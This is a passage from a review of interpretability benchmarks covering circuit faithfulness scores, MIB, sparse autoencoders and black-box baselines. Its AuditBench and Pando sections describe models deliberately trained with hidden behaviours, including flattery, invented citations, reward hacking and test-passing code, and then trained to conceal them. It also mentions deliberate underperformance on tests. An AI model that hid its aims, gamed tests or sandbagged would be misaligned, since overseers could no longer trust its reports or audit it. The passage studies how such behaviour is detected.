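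In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still did not single one out. Their circuit test checks only whether a circuit can do the job alone, and they suggest stricter criteria that also require researchers to justify leaving parts out. The strict term in InterpBench's training already does something similar by making the parts outside the circuit irrelevant, or nearly so. That should eliminate many rival circuits, though not rival interpretations of the same circuit.

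A contestant could therefore submit an explanation that differs from the answer key but passes every available test. Marking it wrong would be unfair, so a benchmark needs a rule for which differences count. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that could be a starting point. It estimates whether two models share an explanation without first finding that explanation. Designers could also take the pragmatic view, discussed by Méloux and colleagues, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. It would then matter much less whether the explanation is unique, but the benchmark would no longer test whether anyone had found the mechanism.

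### Training models to be readable

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by training models that are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to very few others.

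"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" studies models trained so that most of their weights are zero. It uses 20 simple tasks with two possible answers and searches for the smallest circuit that can do each one while everything else is frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head uses the first to find the mark and copies the second to the end.

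Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Averaging dilutes the signal in a long text, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. This is good evidence for the explanation. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which hints that they may do something similar, although different mechanisms can share a weakness.

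The sparse models do not supply ground truth the way Tracr does, because nobody specified their mechanisms in advance. Gao and colleagues found the circuits by analysis, spending about a day on each of three tasks that they chose because the circuits looked simple. They also say that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and that they have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of ordinary models.

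To help explain ordinary models, Gao and colleagues propose "bridges". They train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with translators at every layer that convert between the two models' internal activity. Training rewards the pair for matching the ordinary model's output even when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other. This requirement is demanding, and Gao and colleagues call their results preliminary. Even a successful bridge would show only that the sparse model can stand in for the ordinary one, and Méloux and colleagues' counts suggest that more than one mechanism could do that. Researchers would have a very good hypothesis about the ordinary model, but they would still have to test it.

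The company Guide Labs has tried building in readability at a much larger scale. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. They used an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens of training text with concepts from a library of more than 33,000. Just before the output, the model passes its internal state through a layer of these concepts, plus a channel for whatever they do not cover. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum of the contributions from the concepts and this channel.

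Guide Labs reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It also says that the concept layer's overhead does not grow with scale and that the concepts become cleaner in larger models. These are a developer's claims about its own product, and it used its own measures of interpretability.

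The exact sum shows how much each concept contributed to a word, but not why those concepts were active. That depends on the earlier layers, which are an ordinary transformer that nobody has explained. The concepts' names also depend on the annotator. Steerling-8B is therefore not conclusive evidence of how other models work. It could still be a useful test subject, because organisers could hide the concept layer's readings, ask contestants which concepts produced a given word, and check their answers against the exact contributions. The benchmark would then have a known answer for one step of an eight-billion-parameter model. Steerling-8B might be easier to interpret than an ordinary model, though, because its developers trained it to keep its concepts separate.

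## How should an explanation be scored?

Even when a benchmark's designers know the right answer, they need a rule for scoring the explanations submitted to it. Researchers have used many such rules, and the choice can change which method looks best.

### Faithfulness as a formula

Most scores for circuits are versions of faithfulness. To calculate it, Mueller and colleagues pick a measure m of how strongly a network prefers the right answer, such as the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John". They take this measure for the full model N, for the circuit C with everything else ablated (switched off or given a replacement value), and for the model with every component ablated, written ∅. Then

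faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Suppose the gap is 4.0 in the full model, 3.3 in the circuit and 0.5 with everything ablated. Faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit keeps 80% of the part of the gap that full ablation would remove.

Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% with a simpler ratio, m(C) / m(N), which would give 0.825 here. If we subtract the ablated score, 0 means the circuit does no better than a model with everything ablated, and 1 means it matches the full model.

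Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Some heads lower the model's preference for the correct answer, so a circuit that leaves them out may prefer "Mary" more strongly than the model does. If the circuit's gap were 6.1, its faithfulness would be 1.6. Someone looking for the parts that help a model succeed might welcome that result, but someone who wants to know what the model does, including its mistakes, should count it as an error.

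### How MIB is built

Mueller and colleagues divided MIB into two tracks. The circuit track evaluates methods that find the connections a model needs for a task. The causal-variable track evaluates methods that find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 when adding 17 and 25.

Both tracks use four tasks:

- identifying indirect objects
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
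- answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, where the question itself states the colour
- answering grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which has an easy set and a hard set.

Researchers had already studied indirect objects and arithmetic extensively. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two tasks because they had been studied less. If everyone keeps working on the same tasks, methods may improve only on those tasks. Testing the methods on new tasks shows whether earlier advances were real.

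Four of the five models are ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The fifth is a small network that the team trained to contain a known indirect object circuit, following the InterpBench approach. The circuit results cover 11 of the 20 pairings of language models and task sets, because some models do a task too poorly and others split numbers into separate digits. Only Llama has circuit results for every task set.

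Contestants upload their circuits, or the code and files that locate a variable, and the organisers score them on the private test sets. These sets contain 1,000 examples for indirect objects and for each arithmetic operation, but only 50 for the colour questions. A percentage based on 50 independent questions can be off by up to 14 points in either direction, so small differences on that task could easily be due to chance.

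### Two scores from one curve

A single circuit's faithfulness depends on how many connections the researcher decided to keep. MIB therefore scores a method over many sizes:

1. The method gives every connection in the model an importance score.
2. The evaluators build a series of circuits from the top-ranked connections, keeping 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and finally 100% of the total.
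3. For each circuit, they replace everything outside it with its value on a second input and calculate faithfulness.
4. They plot faithfulness f against the share of connections kept, k, and measure two areas.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best:

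CPR = ∫ f dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

Here are two made-up methods, measured at only three sizes:

| | f at 0% | f at 50% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Method B | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.55 |

Each area is the sum of two strips, each calculated as its width times the average of its two heights. For method B, CPR is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.05. Its distances from 1 are 1, 0.6 and 0, so CMD is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. Method B wins on CPR and loses on CMD because it overshoots the model at 50%.

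If a curve never rises above 1, its CPR and CMD add up to 1, so either score can be calculated from the other. Random circuits in GPT-2 small, for instance, have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. The two scores also differ because Mueller and colleagues build circuits for CPR from the connections that help most, and circuits for CMD from those with the largest effect in either direction.

Both areas give most of their weight to large circuits, because circuits with less than 1% of the connections take up only a hundredth of the range of k. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 2% of the connections and everything from 2% upwards would have a nearly perfect CMD of about 0.015. But 2% of Llama-3-8B's roughly 1.6 million connections is about 32,000, far more than a person could follow. A benchmark for explanations meant for people to read should report scores for the smallest circuits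 separately.

### What the circuit track found

The table gives CMD scores for Llama-3.1 8B. The last row is for information flow routes, which looks for similar vectors instead of testing the effect of a change.

| Method | Indirect objects | Arithmetic | Colour questions | Easy science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Plain attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
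| Integrated gradients between inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients between internal values | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients, scoring neurons | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Integrated gradients between inputs had the best average CMD and CPR scores across the models, although plain attribution patching roughly matched or beat it on CMD for Llama. Scoring neurons instead of connections worked much worse. Mueller and colleagues think this is because MIB counts a neuron as a share of all its component's outgoing connections, which uses up the size limit quickly.

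The best methods are nearly perfect on the two familiar tasks, indirect objects and arithmetic, and clearly worse on the two less familiar ones, which use science questions. A benchmark with only the familiar tasks would have made finding circuits in an eight-billion-parameter model look almost solved. The science questions are also harder, so the gap doesn't prove that researchers had overfitted their methods to old tasks.

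For the network with a known circuit, Mueller and colleagues could check the connections directly. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. Integrated gradients between internal values scored 0.81, plain attribution patching 0.73 and random rankings 0.44. Exact patching of connections scored worst, at 0.28, even though it had the best CMD on GPT-2 small (0.02). The two results come from different networks, and the team ran exact patching on fewer examples. Still, a method that reproduces one model's behaviour very well can evidently rank the wrong connections first in a network whose circuit is known.

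### Scoring a claim about a variable

In the causal-variable track, the organisers supply a hypothesis about the steps a model follows, and contestants have to find where the model stores one of the intermediate results (the variable). They submit a location (a layer and a token), a featurizer that converts the model's list of numbers at that location into features and back, and the features they claim hold the variable.

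Adding 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, while adding 30 + 47 requires no carry. The organisers work through the hypothesised steps for 17 + 25 but set the carry to its value in 30 + 47, which is 0. The result is 32 instead of 42. They then run the language model on 17 + 25 and replace the contestant's chosen features with their values on 30 + 47. If the model answers 32, the claim passes that test. The score, known as interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of pairs for which the hypothesis and the altered model give the same answer. The indirect object task instead uses a score based on the error in the predicted logit gap.

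Well-chosen pairs of inputs can distinguish between two similar claims. Suppose one colour question has options A, B, C and D, and the answer is D. A second question has options labelled E, Z, F and L, and the answer is the third, F. If we replace the chosen features' values in the first question with their values from the second, the model should answer C if those features hold the answer's position, or F if they hold its letter.

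This track also uses RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues about disentangling facts. MIB uses the part about a city's country, continent and language. If someone replaces the features for Paris's continent with those for Tokyo's, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that it is in France. Half of the test questions ask about the altered fact and half about another, so a method that changes nothing or everything gets only about half of them right.

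The next table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers. "Neurons" are the individual numbers in the model's internal vectors, used without a featurizer.

| Features | Answer position | Answer letter | Continent | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77% | 94% | 75% | 54% |
| Neurons | 66% | 86% | 68% | 47% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 58% | 80% | 64% | 38% |
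| Principal components | 53% | 65% | 62% | 37% |
| Whole vector | 46% | 77% | 53% | 35% |

Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it learns its features from examples of the target variable. Comparing sparse autoencoders with neurons is fairer, since a trained search selects useful features from a fixed set in both cases. Averaged across layers, sparse autoencoders scored lower than neurons in all 16 combinations of model and variable on which Mueller and colleagues tested both. In the best single layer, sparse autoencoders scored higher in three combinations, by one point each.

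This is strong evidence against using general-purpose sparse autoencoders to isolate a variable that researchers can already name. It applies less to searches for variables that nobody has thought of, because MIB does not test such searches. A ready-made dictionary of features could be more useful there.

On the carried 1, Gemma-2 scored at chance with every method, and Llama did only slightly better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no variable for the carried 1, or may store it in a form these methods cannot capture. A low score in this track can therefore mean that the method failed or that the organisers' hypothesis was wrong.

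### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language, ran a competition using MIB in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two for finding variables (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

One team averaged the importance scores from four search methods. On the indirect object task, this raised CPR on GPT-2 small from the previous best of 2.30 to 2.43, and on Qwen-2.5 from 1.63 to 1.88. The team has results only for these two models, the smallest in the benchmark. A CPR of 2.43 means that faithfulness averaged 2.43 over all circuit sizes, while a circuit that matched the model would score 1. Averaging therefore improved the search for connections that help with the task, but it did not produce a better description of what GPT-2 small does.

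Another team redrew the training examples many times and dropped connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. The method's CMD scores equalled or nearly equalled the best earlier ones on most tasks, where there was little room left to improve. But on the colour questions in Llama, it scored 0.45, against 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won and that the best one seems to depend on the metric.

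The variable track had larger gains. Both entries added nonlinear steps to distributed alignment search. The simpler one raised Llama's average accuracy from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country, but did not improve accuracy for the carried 1.

Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible featurizer can find almost any variable, even one that is not in the model. In that case the featurizer has learned to compute the variable itself, so the swap succeeds without providing evidence about the model. The more flexible of the two entries did about as well as the simpler one, which is mildly reassuring, but Arad and colleagues still call for more controls. They left the leaderboard open to new entries.

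### How much the scores depend on the test

MIB fixes one way of ablating a model, but other reasonable choices can give very different scores for the same circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this in 2024 by re-testing the indirect object circuit. Faithfulness was lower when they replaced values with those from another sentence than when they replaced them with averages. It was much higher when they cut individual connections instead of whole components, with a median well above 100% in the version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

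The score also depends on whether the gaps are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's gap is 4.0 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the gaps first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they calculated the percentages first. Percentages for single sentences varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

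The ablation method can also change which circuit counts as correct, even in a network whose program is known. Miller and colleagues examined the Tracr network that calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection into its attention head supplies only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so by that test the connection is not part of the circuit, but replacing it with zeros destroys the position information, so by that test it is. An earlier study had used zeros to define the correct circuit but values from other inputs to search for it, and its three search methods all seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

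Méloux and colleagues found similar problems in later work. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across inputs was often about half the average effect. With plain attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, changing only the type of average used as a replacement value made the circuit's answer differ from the full model's on 41% of inputs, up from 19%. When they replaced normal inputs with noisy ones, the circuit also changed with the amount of noise.

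Fixing the ablation method makes MIB's scores comparable, but it also favours searches that use the same method. On GPT-2 small's indirect object task, plain attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it used values from the second input, as the evaluation does, and 0.29 when it used averages. This advantage is legitimate if the second input captures exactly the behaviour researchers want to explain. A ranking would be more convincing if it held up under a second ablation method, and organisers could test this on the circuits already submitted.

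### Proxies and control networks

Developers of sparse autoencoders face a related problem, because they need scores to guide their work long before anyone uses the tool. The usual scores measure how few features an autoencoder uses and how accurately it reconstructs the model's internal activity. *SAEBench* (2025) adds tests closer to practical use, such as whether the autoencoder separates one concept from another. A hierarchical design called a Matryoshka autoencoder separated concepts far better than other designs but had slightly worse reconstructions, so developers who relied on reconstruction alone could have rejected it.

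The practical tests may be unreliable too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits six of them, including RAVEL. The audit uses artificial activity made by adding up a few features at a time from a known list of about 16,000, so the auditors can calculate how good each autoencoder is and check whether the benchmark scores agree. A test that fails this audit is hard to defend, but passing is weaker evidence because the artificial activity has exactly the structure that sparse autoencoders assume, and a real model's activity may not.

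Another check is to apply the tool to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a high score cannot be evidence that the tool has found something the network learned. The title of a 2025 paper states its main result: *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. These metrics measure how well an automatically written description fits the text that activates a feature.

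This is probably because some structure comes from the text itself. Even a random network tends to respond similarly each time it receives the same word, so a feature that responds to one word can be easy to describe. Similarly, Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns for random directions in BERT about as often as for real neurons. Sparse autoencoders may still find something in trained models, but these scores cannot show that they do. In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* re-examined whether they beat random baselines.

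Every suite should therefore include control networks and report each method's score on them. MIB's random circuits provide a different baseline, the score of a bad search on a trained model. A network with random weights would be especially useful for testing flexible featurizers. If a featurizer can be trained to "find" a city's continent in random weights, its success on Llama is poor evidence that Llama stores the continent where the featurizer finds it.

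A random network is a poor control for circuits because it does not systematically favor the right answer, so the full model and the fully ablated model score almost the same. The denominator of the faithfulness formula is then close to zero, and the result can be any number. A better control might be a trained network that does a different task equally well.

### Parts, functions and coverage

A score can reward an explanation for identifying the right parts of the model, for correctly describing what they do, or for covering the whole behaviour. MIB mostly measures whether the right parts were identified. A circuit submission is a list of connections or importance scores, so a team could top the leaderboard without knowing what any attention head computes.

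The causal-variable track tests a claim about function, but the organisers wrote the claim, and contestants only have to locate the variable. Wang and colleagues' main achievement, working out the three-step rule, would therefore earn no points. To grade explanations that contestants write themselves, organisers would need another method, such as testing the explanations' predictions or using language models as judges.

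Coverage is the largest gap. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the network with a known circuit, MIB has no automatic score for completeness, meaning whether a circuit includes everything that contributes to the behaviour. The variable track also discards every example the model gets wrong, so it cannot be used to score explanations of the model's mistakes.

Faithfulness scores can miss an incomplete circuit when a model has backup components. Suppose heads A and B can each copy the right name, and both depend on an earlier head, E. A circuit of E and A reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so it gets a full score despite omitting B. Removing the circuit and checking whether the model can still do the task can also miss the omission. Removing E disables B as well as A, so the model fails and the circuit wrongly appears complete. Mueller and colleagues make the same general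 point, that performance is easy to damage without removing everything relevant.

The network with a known circuit avoids this difficulty, but it may be too easy a test. InterpBench's training method penalises any influence from parts outside the circuit, so a network trained that way should have few backup components for a method to miss. Designers could instead train a network in which two heads can each do the same job, and give full marks only to methods that find both.

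## Does looking inside the model beat questioning it from outside?

A method could top MIB's leaderboard even if researchers learned no more from it than they would by asking the model a few questions. MIB compares interpretability methods with each other and with random circuits, but not with an investigator who never looks inside the model. Reading a model's internals requires access to its weights, special tools and often a lot of computing power. To justify these extra resources, a method should beat a black-box baseline, which is the score reached using only the model's inputs and outputs.

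The comparison is fair only if both sides get the same inputs, the same outputs and the same budget. Suppose auditors with a sparse autoencoder identify a model's hidden preference in 8 audits out of 10, and auditors with only a chat window do so in 5. If the first group also sent the model ten times as many questions, nobody can tell whether the autoencoder made the difference.

### The elicitation confounder

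Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder: a tool that reads internals seems to help, but better prompting would have produced the same gain. They also derive a limit on how much internals can add. Imagine an observer who has some example inputs with the model's answers, plus any explanation the model gives in words, and who must predict its answer to a new input. Adding a tool's output cannot lower the best achievable accuracy, because the observer can ignore it. It can raise that accuracy by at most

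√(I / 2)

where I is the information the tool's output carries about the new answer, beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new input already reveal. The unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. If I is 0.02, the gain cannot exceed 10 percentage points. If the examples and the explanation already contain everything the tool reveals, I is zero and so is the gain, however impressive the tool's output looks.

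The limit applies to the best possible observer. A real observer may miss something in the examples that a tool can help them find, but more careful reasoning about the examples might also reveal it.

### Ten facts and a hidden rule

Zhong and colleagues designed Pando to control how much questioning can reveal. It contains 720 fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2 2B, each of which reads a description containing ten facts and answers yes or no. Depending on the model, the question is whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violates a policy. The hidden rule is a decision tree, a series of tests in which each result determines the next step. A tree's depth, from 1 to 4, is the number of facts it tests before reaching an answer.

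In one illustration, an unauthorised user with a trust score of 22 out of 100 sends a request with a complexity score of 85 and a risk score of 90. The rule has depth 3 and tests oversight, logging and risk, so the other seven facts have no effect. The model answers yes because oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70.

A third of the models learned only to answer. Another third learned to add the true reason, which in this case involves oversight, logging and risk. The rest learned to add a false reason from a separate tree that uses entirely different facts. They would give the same answer but attribute it to the user's lack of authorisation, the low trust score and the complexity of the request.

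For each model, the observer sees ten random inputs with the model's answers and must predict its answers to 90 others. GPT-5.1 reads the examples and writes a rule, which GPT-4.1 then applies. Some versions of this observer also receive one tool's output for the same ten inputs. Another version asks for the model's reasons by starting a reply with the model's answer and the word "because", then letting the model continue.

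If all endpoints are equally likely, ten examples will miss about two of the eight endpoints in a tree of depth 3 and about eight of the sixteen in a tree of depth 4. The observers were right more than 90% of the time at depth 1 but only about 57% to 61% at depth 4.

The table shows average accuracy over all depths. The 90% confidence intervals are about 2 points either way.

| What the observer gets | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
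|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Examples and plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Examples and a sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching estimates how much each fact influences the answer, using a modified gradient calculation. The middle column shows the effect of the confounder. A researcher who tested only models with true explanations, and compared relevance patching with examples alone, would credit the internals with a gain of 6.4 points, even though simply asking the model gains 8.8.

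When the model gives no explanation or a false one, asking it is much less useful, and relevance patching does best of the methods in the table. Its lead grows to about 10 points when there are three examples instead of ten. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which follows influence through a network of learned features, do not reliably improve results in any column.

The tools' outputs for one simple model, which says yes to used cars and no to new ones, suggest why. For one used BMW, relevance patching gives the car's condition the highest score, 7.85, but the price scores almost as high, at 6.82. The autoencoder returns features with descriptions such as "code structure and related programming concepts". Selecting its features another way gives more relevant ones, about BMWs, model years and the condition of items, but these are active because the text mentions those things, whether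 or not they affect the decision.

Zhong and colleagues measured this difference on the car models. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most about 2% for the autoencoder methods. The task suits gradient methods, though, because each fact appears in identifiable words. A decision that depended on something the text only implied would be harder to trace with these methods.

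### A program that never looks inside

Zhong and colleagues also tested a program that uses no language model and no internals. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards any that contradict one of the ten examples, and has the rest vote on each new input. It scores 77.1% on models with no explanation, 76.3% on those with true explanations and 78.5% on those with false ones.

This considerably weakens the case for using the model's internals. Averaged over the three groups, relevance patching beats the examples-only observer by 4.9 points but the program by only 2.0. On models with false explanations, it beats the program by only 0.2 points, and plain gradients do slightly worse than the program. GPT-5.1 evidently failed to use some of the information in the examples, so part of the apparent gain from internals may be due to an imperfect baseline.

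The program has its own advantage because it assumes the rule is a decision tree. GPT-5.1 could propose any kind of rule, and an auditor of a real model would not know the right kind either. Pando also provides better evidence that relevance patching extracts real information, in a score for how well an observer identifies which facts matter. The score combines the share of the observer's chosen facts that are correct with the share of the correct facts that the observer finds. On models without explanations, relevance patching scores 78.4%, the program 68.0% and the examples-only observer 61.6%.

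A fairer test would give the program the scores from relevance patching, so that it could favour trees that use the highest-scoring facts. If its accuracy rose, the gain could not be due to GPT-5.1's weaknesses. Because every tool will look good against a weak baseline, black-box baselines should include the best method anyone can devise, and organisers should invite improvements to them just as they invite new interpretability methods.

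### Word counts and prompts

An earlier benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), shows how strong very simple baselines can be. It tested how well methods detect whether a text contains a concept and how well they steer a model to include the concept in its replies. The benchmark used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2 2B and two in Gemma-2 9B, and another language model wrote labelled examples of each concept.

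The simplest method that reads internals is the difference in means. It takes the model's average internal state on texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't, which gives a direction. It detects the concept by measuring how far a new text's internal state points in that direction, and it steers the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the internal state.

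A language model gave each steered reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Detection scores use AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with a small add-on (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
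| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe (a simple trained classifier) | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting steers far better than any method in the table that alters internal activity. Wu and colleagues' new method, which learns one direction for both detection and steering, came closest among those methods, scoring 0.543. The difference in means did best on detection, but a classifier that only counts words scored 0.028 lower. Word counts do well partly because a language model wrote the texts, and its habits leave clues in the vocabulary. A detection test like this can show very little added benefit from reading internals.

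The sparse autoencoder was at a disadvantage because it learned its features without labelled examples and an automatic system generated their descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917, but the steering score stayed about the same, at 0.157.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that autoencoders were underrated. They labelled features by matching them with the topic tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering came close to the fine-tuning baseline but did not match prompting. Their procedure filters for features likely to steer well and then keeps only the 50 best matches from each site, so the result shows how well autoencoders can steer at their best, not how often they work. Prompting also improved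 with the new labels, possibly because they were easier to understand.

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can be an unfair baseline for steering, because companies train these models to follow instructions. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether a feature's label is accurate, since steering tests whether the feature causes the expected change. But prompting is the easiest option for someone who just wants to control a model, and a benchmark that left it out would mislead them.

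### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Steering starts from a known concept. An auditor usually has the harder job of finding a problem that nobody has named. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways:

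- **Demonstrations.** The model trained on 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** The model trained on 40,000 invented documents reporting that a fictional model, PRISM-4, has the behaviour. A system prompt later tells the model that it is PRISM-4.

Many of the resulting models described their hidden behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The researchers therefore collected prompts that produced these admissions and trained the models not to make them. One version of this training used only rewritten replies with the admissions removed. The other, called KTO, also penalised the original replies and worked better. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training gave 56 models.

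The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that can chat with the target and use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if another model judges any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tools worked from outside the model, drawing unusual outputs from the target by having it continue raw text, write the user's next message, or begin its reply with words chosen by someone else. These tools gave no benefit when the investigator wrote the inputs itself (34.5% to 35.0%). When another language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time, success rose to 58.0% for continuing text, 53.2% for writing user messages and 51.6% for dictating the start of a reply.

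The modest gain mentioned earlier from tools that read or altered internals came on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. On the models with KTO training, these tools lowered average success by 3.5 to 3.8 points compared with chat alone. Steering models towards honesty was harmful overall, at 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads.

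These comparisons do not isolate the value of internals, because the black-box tools could use more varied inputs. The autoencoder tool always returned features from the same 50 prompts, and the investigator could not request others. The best black-box tools produced new inputs each time, guided by the investigator's hints. Running the autoencoder on those same inputs would show whether its features add anything to the replies.

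Tuning may also have affected the results. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the tools' settings, such as the steering strength, using 12 of the models that count towards the final results. All 12 had the weaker concealment training, which may partly explain why the tools that examine internals did better on that kind of model than on KTO-trained ones.

### When a tool works but the audit fails

Full audits are expensive to run, so Sheshadri and colleagues used two quicker tests while developing their tools. In one, they gave a language model all of a tool's output at once and had it make ten guesses at the behaviour. In the other, they counted how many individual outputs contained strong evidence of the behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the investigator, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

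In two-thirds of the audits that offered the basic text-continuation tool, the investigator never used it. In other cases the tool distracted the investigator. Investigators with summaries of earlier automated test conversations questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and their overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

The investigator also sometimes saw the right evidence but missed its meaning. One model writes code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. It made the same kind of mistake with evidence from outside the model. Summaries of another model's conversations directly described that model's growing enthusiasm, but the investigator misread this as flattery.

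A benchmark should therefore report both a tool's stand-alone score and its audit score. A tool that scores well on its own but poorly in an audit may only need a better investigator, but a weak investigator would not explain poor scores on both tests.

Even an impressive gain from an interpretability tool needs to be compared with black-box methods. In one case, a model trained on documents was sceptical of proposed rules for AI. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder. But a black-box method, in which another model wrote varied text for the target to continue, led to success in 15. Another interpretability tool, which translates the model's internal activity into ordinary language, led to success in 14.

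Human auditors have done better in at least one case. In an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, teams of people investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal this aim. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of the tools from the teams' skill. People also cannot repeat the game once they know the answer, so later work replaced them with AI investigators.

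Questioning from outside has limits too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. When a model's wrong answers look normal, a questioner has little evidence of deliberate underperformance, so this is a natural case for testing whether access to the model's internals helps.

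### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

Pando and AuditBench both use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property. Their results may not hold for behaviours that arise during ordinary training, which usually come from many influences rather than brief extra training on one thing.

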